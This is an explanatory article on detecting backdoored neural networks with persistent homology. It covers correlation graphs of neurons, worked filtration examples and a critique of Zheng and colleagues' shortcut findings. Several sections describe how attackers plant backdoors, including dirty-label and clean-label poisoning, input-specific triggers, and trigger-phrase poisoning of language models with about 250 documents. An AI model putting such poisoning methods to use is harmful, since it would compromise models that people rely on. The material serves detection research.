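# Topological signatures for detecting backdoored neural networks

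## Backdoored networks, the auditor's task and the idea of persistent homology

A backdoored neural network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker chose in advance. When the trigger is present, the network gives the output that the attacker wants. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might classify ordinary stop signs correctly but classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Many researchers call such a network a "Trojaned model." A clean model is a network trained without a backdoor.

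Topological detection is one way to look for backdoored models before anyone relies on them. A topological detector records how neurons fire together over many inputs and describes the shape of that pattern with persistent homology, a tool from topology. It then checks whether the shape resembles that of known backdoored models. In the best-known result, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues reported unusually strong links between early and late layers in backdoored image classifiers (*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, 2021).

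### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers two situations. In one, a user pays an outside party to train a network. In the other, a user downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it. In both, someone the user has no strong reason to trust controls the original training and can poison the data. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them a false label, and trains the network on the clean and poisoned images together.

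A short formula describes a triggered image:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask the same size as the image, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and the trigger's pixel replaces it where the mask is 1. Values in between blend the two, making the trigger fainter.

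Zheng and colleagues illustrate the attack with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker puts a small white mark, shaped like the Greek letter λ, in the upper left corner of some images of the digit 9 and labels them 0. Training pushes the network to match the labels of both the marked and the unmarked 9s, which it can do only if its output depends on the mark. The trained network classifies a normal 9 as 9 and a marked 9 as 0, whereas a clean model classifies both as 9.

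Ordinary testing on clean validation images does not expose the backdoor. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger on MNIST and tried all 90 combinations of a source digit and a false label. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and sometimes slightly lower. They gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images.

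Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues backdoored a detector of US traffic signs and then retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs but 61.6% when the trigger, a sticker, was present. The same sticker lowered the score of a comparison network with no backdoor by only 2.5 percentage points.

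Poisoned data is the most common route in the research literature, but attackers can also edit a network's weights directly or hide the behaviour in its architecture, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). This is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection that began in 2020. It also states that nobody has yet seen hidden triggers of this kind in use outside research, so the evidence on detectors comes from backdoors that researchers planted.

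### Kinds of trigger

The λ mark is a fixed patch, a small pattern that is the same on every triggered image. Fixed patches are easy to make and networks learn them reliably, but they have two weaknesses for the attacker. A defender can search for the pattern because it works on every image, and the poisoned training images have labels that are plainly wrong.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how much wrong labels help reveal poisoned images. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

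Their alternative is the label-consistent trigger, for which every poisoned training image keeps a label that looks correct to a person. (The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls such attacks "clean-label" and the ordinary kind "dirty-label".) Just adding the mark to correctly labelled birds does not work, because the network can recognise the birds without it. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, this method exceeded 50% success for only one class. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the birds slightly before adding the mark, so that they still looked like birds but were hard for a network to classify. The mark became the easier cue, and the network learned to rely on it. At test time, the attacker can add the mark to any picture to make the network classify it as "bird".

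An input-dependent trigger removes the other weakness, reliance on a single reusable pattern. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a second network to generate a trigger specific to each image. During training, about a tenth of the images carry their own trigger and the attacker's label. Another tenth carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their true label, which teaches the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the backdoored network assigned the attacker's label to 99.3% of images with their own trigger and correctly classified 88.2% of images with a trigger made for another image. A defence that assumes one pattern for all inputs therefore has no such pattern to find.

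To attack a language model, the attacker inserts a word or phrase into the text rather than blending a pattern into pixels. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that contained a few documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The trigger can also be the length of the input alone, as Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes.

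Attacks also differ in which inputs the trigger affects. In a one-to-one attack, the trigger turns one source class into one target class, so a 9 with the trigger is classified as a 0, but a 4 with the trigger is still classified as a 4. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger sends every class to the same target. In an all-to-all attack, it sends each class to a different one, for example every digit $i$ to $i+1$. A one-to-one backdoor requires the network to recognise both the trigger and the source class. To make sure that their networks learned this combination and not the trigger alone, the TrojAI team often also put the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct. Gu and colleagues use "single target" for one-to-one attacks, while Nguyen and Tran use it for all-to-one attacks.

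### What the auditor has, and what is missing

An auditor usually receives a model after training. Reese and colleagues built TrojAI around this case because organisations often take models from vendors or open repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. The auditor has the weights and a few clean inputs. Zheng and colleagues assume the same, and the TrojAI image data they use includes about 200 clean images per model. Some detectors also need reference models, already known to be clean or backdoored, to learn the difference.

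Some defences assume more than this, and others assume less. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes a "black-box" defender who can only send inputs and read the outputs. A topological detector cannot work that way because it needs the activity of individual neurons. At the other extreme, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads the weights of the last layer and uses no inputs.

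The auditor has neither the training data, where the poison might be visible, nor the trigger. Without the trigger, the auditor cannot test for the backdoor directly, and guessing the trigger is impractical. A black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 512 possible patterns and fits in 676 positions on an MNIST image, which makes about 346,000 candidates. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of patterns rises to roughly 5 × 10²¹. One response is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that sets off the suspected backdoor. Topological detectors instead look for a trace that the backdoor may leave in the network's internal activity even when no trigger is present.

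An auditor can also mistake a clean network for a backdoored one. A badly trained network may consistently confuse two classes even without an attacker, and Reese and colleagues report that such errors caused many false alarms throughout TrojAI.

All of this concerns model-level detection, which tries to determine whether a given network has a backdoor. Input-level detection checks whether a particular input carries a trigger, usually while the model is in use. STRIP, for example, blends other images into the input and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction should change for a normal image, while a trigger tends to keep it the same. The input-level defender has the advantage that any trigger is present in the input being examined. But the check has to run on every input, and it can't detect a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

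### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues define it for a classifier $f$, a function $T$ that adds the trigger, and a target label $y_{\text{target}}$ as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class, since they would count as successes even without a backdoor. For a one-to-one attack, only images of the source class should count. A detection experiment means little unless its backdoors work, so Zheng and colleagues kept backdoored MNIST models only if the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time and accuracy on clean images was at least 97%.

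"Accuracy" has two meanings in this literature. A classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly, while a detector's accuracy is the share of models, or of inputs, that it correctly identifies as clean or backdoored. When half the models in a test are backdoored, as is common, random guessing gives a detection accuracy of about 50%.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a model counts as backdoored. The AUC, or area under the curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean models score 0.7 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold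 of 0.5, the accuracy is also 75%. If every score is halved, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but at the same threshold the detector calls all four models clean and its accuracy drops to 50%.

TrojAI ran into this problem. Its first main metric heavily penalized confident mistakes, and research teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities. The programme later switched to AUC to measure how well detectors distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones.

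An auditor still has to set a threshold, which affects both the true-positive rate (the share of backdoored models caught) and the false-positive rate (the share of clean models wrongly flagged). Yu and colleagues report rates of 97.17% and 0.95% for their detector on a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models. These rates are strong, but if 100 models in a repository of 100,000 had backdoors, a detector with the same rates would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 950 clean ones.

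### Persistent homology on four points

Topology studies properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces and the number of holes. Homology counts them. A set of data points has no obvious shape in this sense because the points are all separate. Joining points that lie close together gives them a shape, but that shape depends on what counts as close. Persistent homology avoids choosing one distance by trying every distance and recording which pieces and holes appear and disappear as the distance increases.

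As a threshold $t$ rises from zero, we draw an edge between two points once their distance is at most $t$, and fill in a triangle once all three of its edges are present. A triangle therefore enters at the length of its longest edge. The growing sequence of graphs and filled triangles is a filtration, and this construction gives the Vietoris–Rips filtration. For a neural network, each point is a neuron, and the distance between two neurons is one minus the correlation of their activations.

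Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are enough to show the whole procedure. The diagonals have length √2, or about 1.414.

| Threshold | What enters | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The four points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 | The two diagonals and all the triangles | 1 | 0 |

At the start there are four components, or connected pieces, each a single point. Nothing changes until the threshold reaches 1, when all four sides enter. If we add them one at a time, each of the first three sides joins two components into one, and by convention one of the two dies while the other lives on. The fourth side connects points that already belong to the same component, so it closes a ring, which is a loop because nothing fills its middle. At 1.414 the diagonals enter. Either diagonal cuts the square into two triangles, both now filled, which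 together cover the hole, so the loop dies.

The threshold at which a component or loop appears is its birth, the threshold at which it disappears is its death, and death minus birth is its persistence. In the square, three components have birth 0 and death 1, and the fourth never dies. The loop has birth 1, death 1.414 and persistence 0.414.

A persistence diagram plots these pairs with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. A feature cannot die before it is born, so every point lies on or above the diagonal, where birth equals death. Points far above the diagonal represent features that last over a wide range of thresholds, and points close to it represent features that vanish soon after they appear. A barcode shows the same information as bars that run from birth to death. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) uses barcodes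 for language models.

Persistence reflects the size of a hole. Six points at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 also form a loop at threshold 1, but this loop encloses more space and lasts until about 1.732, so its persistence is about 0.732. Random scatter in the data tends to produce many small, short-lived loops. Analysts therefore focus more on long-lived loops, although how long a loop must last to be considered meaningful depends on the data.

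Persistence diagrams are also well suited to comparing networks. Neuron 17 in one network has no particular counterpart in another, even when both have the same architecture, so comparing two tables of correlations entry by entry makes little sense. A persistence diagram depends only on the distances among the points, so renumbering them does not change it. It also allows comparisons between networks of different sizes.

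### Comparing two diagrams

The usual measure of how far apart two diagrams are is the bottleneck distance. Pair each point of one diagram with a point of the other. The cost of a pair is the difference in birth or the difference in death, whichever is larger, and the cost of the whole pairing is that of its worst pair. The bottleneck distance is the lowest cost that any pairing can achieve. For diagrams $X$ and $Y$, Zheng and colleagues write it in their supplement as

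$$d_B(X,Y) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \sup_{p \in X}\; \lVert p - \gamma(p) \rVert_\infty$$

where $\gamma$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of $X$ with $Y$.

Two diagrams rarely have the same number of points, so such a pairing is usually impossible with those points alone. The definition therefore adds every point of the diagonal line to both diagrams. A feature with no partner can then pair with the nearest point on the diagonal, at a distance of half its persistence. In effect, the measure treats a missing feature as one with zero persistence. Removing the square's loop changes the diagram by a distance of about 0.207, while removing a very short-lived loop changes it by almost nothing.

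The stability theorem, which Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer published in 2007, guarantees that if no distance between two points changes by more than some amount, the bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is at most that amount. For example, if one side of the square grows from 1 to 1.1 and the other distances stay the same, the three remaining sides still connect all the points at threshold 1, but the loop closes at 1.1 instead of 1. The diagram moves by 0.1, the most the theorem allows.

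An auditor with few inputs will have some error in the estimated correlations between neurons. If no estimate is off by more than 0.05, the persistence diagram is also off by at most 0.05, and this error cannot create or destroy a loop with a persistence above 0.1.

The guarantee does not hold in reverse, so two networks with similar diagrams may still be wired quite differently. If the four points are in a row, one unit apart, instead of in a square, the components merge exactly as before and no lasting loop forms, so the two diagrams differ by only 0.207. But the distance between the first point and the last grows from 1 to 3.

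## How neuron activity becomes a persistence diagram

Zheng and colleagues treat each neuron as a point and count two neurons as close when their activity rises and falls together over many inputs.

### From activations to distances

The first step is to feed the network $n$ inputs, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and record how strongly each neuron responds to each one. The $n$ numbers recorded for neuron $i$ form its activation vector. These vectors all have the same length, so we can directly compare neurons from different layers.

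Zheng and colleagues compare the vectors with a generalised correlation. They choose a function $\psi$ that takes the activations of two neurons on one input, average it over all the inputs, and rescale the result:

$$\Psi(v_i,v_j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\psi\big(v_i(x_l),v_j(x_l)\big),\qquad \rho_{ij}=\frac{\Psi(v_i,v_j)}{\sqrt{\Psi(v_i,v_i)\,\Psi(v_j,v_j)}}$$

If $\psi$ subtracts each neuron's mean and multiplies what is left, $\rho$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If $\psi$ multiplies the raw activations, $\rho$ is an uncentred correlation, also known as cosine similarity. The distance between the two neurons is

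$$w_{ij}=1-\rho_{ij}$$

Suppose that neuron A has the activations 0, 2, 0, 2 on four inputs. Its distances to three other neurons depend on which correlation we use:

| Neuron | Activations | Distance from A, centred | Distance from A, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| C | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| D | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2 | 1 |

B rises and falls exactly with A, C varies independently of A, and D moves in the opposite direction to A. The centred distance clearly distinguishes these cases and ignores the fact that B's activations are larger than A's. The uncentred distance puts C fairly close to A merely because both are active some of the time. It also never exceeds 1 when activations can't be negative, as after the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

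Repeating the calculation for every pair of $m$ neurons gives the correlation graph, which has $m$ nodes and $m(m-1)/2$ edges, each with its distance.

Pearson correlation is undefined for a neuron with the same activation on every input, because the neuron's variance is zero and the formula divides by zero. In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) use a similar graph and leave out such neurons, reasoning that they act only as a fixed offset. In a backdoored network, though, this rule would remove a neuron that responds only to the trigger if none of the inputs contain the trigger.

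The quantity $1-\rho$ is not a true mathematical distance, because two different neurons can be at distance 0 and a detour through a third neuron can be shorter than the direct route. Ballester and colleagues point out that the Vietoris–Rips filtration can nevertheless be built from any table of pairwise numbers, and that the stability theorem still holds. For the Pearson version, using $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ instead would ensure that no detour is shorter than the direct route, since this is the straight-line distance between the two standardised activation vectors. The edges would stay in the same order, so the same components and loops would appear, but at different thresholds.

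### Links without connections

An edge in the correlation graph represents the correlation between two neurons' activity, not a connection in the network. In a plain feedforward network, each neuron receives signals only from the layer before it, but two neurons with no direct connection can still be strongly correlated. One may influence the other through the layers between them, or both may respond to the same feature of the input.

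In a backdoored digit classifier, for example, an early neuron might respond to the attacker's mark, and a neuron many layers later might raise the score for the attacker's label. Both would be active on marked images and inactive on the rest. The correlation graph would place them close together, whereas a diagram of the network's wiring would show a long chain of neurons between them. Zheng and colleagues later call this kind of link a shortcut.

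High correlation does not establish that the early neuron causes the late one to fire. The graph depends on the inputs as much as on the network, so a different set of images can produce a different graph from the same weights. For example, if no image carries the mark, the two neurons may show no relationship.

### Earlier graphs of neural networks

Earlier topological studies mostly built their graphs from a network's own connections. Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, did this to detect adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. They built a separate graph for each image, where the strength of an edge was the size of the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the connection's weight. Strong edges entered the filtration first. Their detector used the way components merged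 to identify adversarial MNIST images with 98% accuracy.

They set loops aside, partly because it was unclear what a loop meant in such a graph. Loops also reveal little there because no triangle ever fills them. A triangle needs three neurons that are all connected to one another, which is impossible when all connections run between neighbouring layers. Gebhart and Schrater had to assign all surviving loops the same death value.

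A later paper, *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022), criticised the method for finding differences without explaining them. It also noted that the method needs a diagram of the whole network for every input, and that the computation this requires had limited the experiments to networks of three or four layers.

*Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes this kind of graph, which depends on the input, from a static graph made of the weights alone. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) used the static kind in *Neural Persistence*. They divided every weight's absolute value by the largest in the network and then, one layer at a time, added connections from the strongest to the weakest. Every neuron starts as its own component at the value 1, and components merge at the weight $w$ of the connection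 that joins them, so a component's persistence is $1-w$. Neural persistence combines these values into one number per layer. Rieck and colleagues used it instead of held-out validation data to decide when to stop training.

This method needs no inputs and little computation, most of which is sorting the weights. But *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) found that in deep networks the measure adds little information beyond the variance of the weights. A static graph examined one layer at a time also cannot contain a link between an early layer and a late one, whatever the network has learned.

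The closest predecessor of the backdoor work is *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, in which Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020) tried to predict how much worse a network would perform on new data than on its training data. They linked highly correlated nodes even when no path connected them in the network, and built the Vietoris–Rips filtration from those correlations. To keep the graph manageable, they used one node for each filter in a convolutional layer and took the filter's mean output as its activation. (A filter scans the whole image for one local pattern, so it produces many outputs per image.)

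For each network, they computed the average persistence of its loops and the average midpoint between birth and death, then fitted a linear formula to predict the gap between training and test performance. The predictions missed the measured test performance by an average of 8.45 percentage points for object recognition and 4.60 for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Some errors were much larger when they left a whole dataset out of the fitting, reaching 22.46 points for a four-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

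| Method | What links two neurons | Inputs used | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebhart and Schrater | A connection, weighted by activation × weight | One per graph | Components | Finding adversarial inputs |
| Rieck and colleagues | A connection, weighted by its strength | None | Components, layer by layer | Deciding when to stop training |
| Corneanu and colleagues | Correlated activity | Training data | Loops | Predicting test performance |
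| Zheng and colleagues | Correlated activity | Clean or triggered inputs | Components and loops | Finding backdoored models |

Zheng and colleagues reused the correlation graph to detect backdoors. They also examined which neurons make up the loops, whereas Corneanu and colleagues had used the loops only as numbers in a formula. Among the networks Corneanu and colleagues studied, loops persisted longer in those that overfitted less. Ballester and colleagues found that similar summaries group networks by depth. An unusually persistent loop could therefore reflect how well a network generalises or how many layers it has, rather than a backdoor, so a fair comparison needs clean and backdoored models that match in both respects.

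### Reading the diagram

With these distances, the filtration works as it did for the four points of the square, with strongly correlated pairs joining first. Chen (2021), a co-author of the backdoor paper, informally interprets the resulting components and loops in his slides, *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks*. A component dies at the distance where two clusters of neurons merge, as in hierarchical clustering, so a low average death distance means that the clusters are close together. A long-lived loop is a ring of neurons in which each correlates strongly with its neighbours but only weakly with those on the other side.

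Zheng and colleagues stop at triangles. Adding solid tetrahedra, each formed by four neurons that are all close to one another, would make it possible to measure hollow voids as well as loops. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (2026) applies the same construction to living neurons, using recordings from brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and includes voids.

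### The cost of the triangles

Any three neurons form a triangle, so the number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons. In the preprint of their paper, Zheng and colleagues report timings for graphs of 1,496 neurons. The full complex, meaning all the nodes, edges and triangles together, has this many pieces, or simplices:

$$1496+\binom{1496}{2}+\binom{1496}{3}=1{,}496+1{,}118{,}260+556{,}893{,}480=558{,}013{,}236$$

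Triangles make up 99.8% of the total. Doubling the number of neurons would produce about eight times as many triangles, and 10,000 neurons would produce about 167 billion.

The main computation, a matrix reduction, took an average of 28.05 seconds per model, with a standard deviation of 45.78 seconds, on one core of a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. A full complex took much longer than this average. Zheng and colleagues first ran Ripser, a fast program for computing persistence diagrams, to find the largest death value. They then removed every edge longer than that, since the diagram doesn't change past that value. This made the complex smaller for 16 of the 20 models for which they list timings. One complex was reduced to 664,494 simplices and took less than half a second. The four models that kept all 558 million simplices took between 121 and 153 seconds.

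Those four kept every edge at a cut-off of 1.0001, which means none of their 1.1 million pairs of neurons had a correlation noticeably below zero. Pearson correlations among so many pairs would almost certainly include negative values, so the code behind these timings probably used an uncentred correlation or some other measure that cannot be negative.

Two minutes per model is short enough for an audit, but most modern networks have far more than 1,496 neurons. Corneanu and colleagues considered about 10,000 nodes a practical upper limit, and computing the persistent homology of VGG16, a standard image classifier, took them 5 minutes and 15 seconds even with one node per filter. Ballester and colleagues instead repeatedly sample neurons, favouring those with high activations, and combine the results. That may suit the study of generalisation, but a detector that sampled this way could miss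 neurons that have low activations until the trigger appears.

Leaving out the triangles would save much more. *Functional Connectivity Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version of persistent homology that works on the edges alone and takes time proportional to $n\log n$ for $n$ edges. But without triangles, loops are never filled in, so this version cannot distinguish a large, lasting hole from the loop formed by three neurons close together.

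### Finding the neurons in a loop

A persistence diagram gives the birth and death of a loop but does not show which neurons are in it. Zheng and colleagues use the matrix reduction to identify those neurons, so they can see which layers the loop passes through.

The algorithm begins with a table of zeros and ones called the boundary matrix. Each edge has a column that marks its two endpoints, and each triangle has a column that marks its three edges. Rows and columns follow the order in which the pieces enter the filtration. The algorithm processes the columns from left to right. If an earlier column has its last mark in the same row as the current column's last mark, the algorithm adds the earlier column to the current one, and any marks they share cancel. It repeats this until the current column is empty or no earlier column has its last mark in the same row.

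The square shows how this produces a loop. We can label its corners A, B, C and D and add its sides in the order AB, BC, CD, DA.

1. The columns for AB, BC and CD have their last marks at B, C and D. Each of these edges joins two components.
2. The column for DA marks A and D. Adding the columns for CD, BC and AB in turn empties it, which means that DA has closed a loop.
3. The diagonal AC enters, followed by the triangle ABC. The triangle's column marks AB, BC and AC.
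4. The triangle ACD enters. Its column marks CD, DA and AC. The last mark, AC, clashes with that of ABC, so the algorithm adds the two columns. AC cancels, leaving AB, BC, CD and DA.

The last mark in the final column is DA, so the triangle ACD ends the loop that DA began. The loop is born at 1, the length of DA, and dies at 1.414, the threshold at which ACD enters. The same column lists the edges of a representative loop, here the four sides of the square.

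Reducing this matrix directly was too slow for a real network. Ripser is fast partly because it never stores the matrix explicitly, but this makes it hard to extract the loops. Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote their own program. It first reduces a related table, the coboundary matrix, which records which triangles each edge belongs to instead of which edges each triangle has. This gives the same diagram much faster. The program then uses the result to build a much sparser boundary matrix, reduces it, and extracts the loops. For the four full complexes, the second reduction added only 5 to 9 seconds.

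A hole can have more than one representative loop. Suppose we add a fifth point, E, just outside the square, at a distance of 0.6 from both A and B. By threshold 1, the triangle ABE has filled in. A loop around the square can now go straight from A to B or go through E. Both loops surround the same hole, so the diagram contains one point for both. Which loop the program returns can depend on details such as the order in which it processes edges of equal length.

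In a network, a loop's birth and death are well defined, but its list of neurons depends partly on which representative is chosen. A long edge between an early and a late layer might appear in one representative but not another. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that many loops can represent the same hole, and that finding the best one, such as the shortest, is a difficult research problem. They use the one their algorithm returns.

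### An example with eight neurons

Zheng and colleagues also show in their Proposition 1 that a backdoor can change the persistence diagram, using an example small enough to check completely. They chose the weights by hand, and they note that the data need not resemble a real poisoned dataset.

The inputs fall into four equally common clusters at the corners of a square. An input's true class depends only on whether it is on the left or right. Clean inputs lie at the bottom, and the trigger moves an input to the top. The clean network classifies by left and right, regardless of height. The backdoored network does the same at the bottom but gives the opposite class at the top. Each network has two hidden layers of four neurons, and every neuron outputs either 0 or 1. Both networks receive inputs from all four corners, so half the inputs carry the trigger. The calculation ignores the slight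 overlap between clusters.

In the clean network, four of the eight neurons fire for inputs on the right and the other four for inputs on the left. Neurons in the same group have correlation 1 and distance 0, while neurons in different groups have correlation −1 and distance 2. The neurons therefore form two clusters, which merge at threshold 2. All the remaining edges and triangles enter at the same threshold, so no loop persists.

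The backdoored network has to take height into account. Its first layer has one neuron for each side of the square: left, right, top and bottom. Its second layer has one neuron for each corner, which fires only when the neurons for both adjoining sides fire. For example, the top-right neuron fires when the top and right neurons do.

A side neuron fires on 1/2 of the inputs and has variance 1/4. A corner neuron fires on 1/4 of them and has variance 3/16. The top and top-right neurons fire together on 1/4 of the inputs, so their centred correlation is

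$$\rho=\frac{\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14}{\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.577$$

and their distance is about 0.423. The same calculation gives the other distances:

| Pair of neurons | Example | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corner and a side next to it | Top-right and top | 0.577 | 0.423 |
| Two sides that meet | Top and right | 0 | 1 |
| Two corners | Top-right and top-left | −0.333 | 1.333 |
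| A corner and a side away from it | Top-right and left | −0.577 | 1.577 |
| Opposite sides | Left and right | −1 | 2 |

At threshold 0.423, every corner neuron connects to the two side neurons next to it. The loop is born at this threshold, because these eight edges form a closed path around the square (top, top-right, right, bottom-right, and so on back to the top).

At threshold 1, edges appear between sides that meet, such as top and right. Each edge completes a triangle with the corner neuron between the two sides, and the triangle fills immediately. The new edges form a ring that doesn't pass through the corners, but its middle is still empty.

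At threshold 1.333, every pair of corner neurons is connected, including the diagonal pairs. Each side neuron now forms a filled triangle with its two corners, so we can slide the ring onto the edges between corners. The triangles between the corners then cover the middle, and the loop dies. Its persistence is $1.333-0.423$, or about 0.911.

The bottleneck distance between the two networks' loop diagrams, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is about 0.455, not the 0.9 or more given in the proposition. The clean network's diagram has no loop, so the ring must pair with the nearest point on the diagonal, at a distance of half the ring's persistence. The proposition's figure matches the full persistence. It would be correct if the distance between paired points were the sum of the differences in birth and death, but Zheng and colleagues use the larger of the two.

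The size of the signal also depends on the correlation measure. With uncentred correlations, the ring is born at 0.293 and dies at 1, so its persistence is 0.707. Ballester and colleagues use $1-|\rho|$, which treats neurons with opposite activity as identical, so the left and right neurons coincide, as do the top and bottom ones. The single ring then becomes three loops, each with a persistence of 0.244.

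A more serious limitation is that the ring comes from the function the network computes, not from the attack itself. The backdoored network's answer depends on whether the input is on the right or at the top, but not both. Many legitimate tasks could require this function, called exclusive-or. A clean network trained on data whose true labels follow the same rule could develop the same eight neurons and show the same ring.

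The ring can even appear in a clean network for the original task. The diagram covers only the hidden neurons, so it does not depend on how the output layer uses them. If the output layer assigns diagonally opposite corners to the same class, the network has the backdoor. If it instead assigns both right-hand corners to one class and both left-hand corners to the other, the network ignores the trigger. The hidden neurons and the diagram are identical in both cases. (The output weights printed in the supplement group the two top corners together and the two bottom corners together. That network would report only whether the trigger is present, which appears to be a misprint.)

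The ring also disappears if the inputs contain no triggers. On clean inputs, the bottom neuron always fires, and the top neuron and both top corners never fire. These four neurons are constant, so they drop out of the graph. Of the other four, the bottom-right neuron duplicates the right neuron, and the bottom-left neuron duplicates the left neuron. They form two clusters that merge at threshold 2 with no loop, as in the clean network.

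## The reported shortcuts between early and late layers

Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored image classifiers to see whether backdoors change the persistence diagrams of trained networks, not just those of a hand-built example.

### The comparison of 140 networks

All the networks were ResNet18 models, standard 18-layer image classifiers, trained on MNIST digits. The backdoored ones had learned a one-to-one attack, triggered by a small mark in a random corner. Both groups classified about 99% of clean images correctly.

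Zheng and colleagues fed every network images from the poisoned dataset, some with the mark and some without, then built the correlation graph and its persistence diagram for each network. An auditor would not have these images, but the aim was to look for a difference under the best possible conditions.

Two features of the diagrams distinguished the groups. In the backdoored networks, components died earlier on average and the most persistent loop lasted longer. Both differences had p-values that round to 0.000. Zheng and colleagues picked these two features after looking at several, which makes a chance finding more likely, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for p-values this small.

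Chen notes in his slides that the distribution of maximum persistence across the backdoored networks had two peaks, and that only some of these networks had highly persistent loops.

Too few inputs could also distort the correlations and create a false difference. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound on this error. Suppose there are $N$ networks with at most $m$ neurons each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every diagram is within a bottleneck distance of $\varepsilon$ from the one that unlimited inputs would give, provided that each network receives at least

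$$\frac{16R^6}{\varepsilon^2 r^4}\,\log\frac{Nm^2}{\delta}$$

inputs. Here $R$ is an upper limit on the size of $\psi$, the function that compares two activations, and $r$ is a lower limit on a neuron's average $\psi$ with itself. For 140 networks of 1,496 neurons, with $R=r=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 36,000 inputs. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this is achievable. But the requirement rises steeply if some neurons are nearly silent, because halving $r$ multiplies it by 16. The bound also covers only the choice of inputs. It gives no assurance that networks trained on other data would differ in the same way.

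Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison using clean images with individual pixels changed, and both differences remained significant. Some topological difference can therefore be detected without the trigger, but this result does not show whether the same neurons are responsible.

### How a shortcut can produce a loop

When Zheng and colleagues traced the most persistent loops, they often found an edge between an early and a late layer in the backdoored networks, but hardly ever in the clean ones. For the loops they illustrate, they used a death cut-off of 0.35, so every edge in those loops is a strong link, with a correlation of at least 0.65.

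A small example shows why such an edge might matter. Suppose there are six neurons, one in each of six successive layers. Each is at distance 0.4 from the neuron in the next layer, and all other pairs are at distance 0.7. The neurons join in a chain at threshold 0.4. All the remaining edges and triangles enter together at 0.7, so no loop persists. If the distance between the first and last neurons is instead 0.4, this single cross-layer shortcut closes the chain into a loop at threshold 0.4. The loop lasts until 0.7, so its persistence is 0.3.

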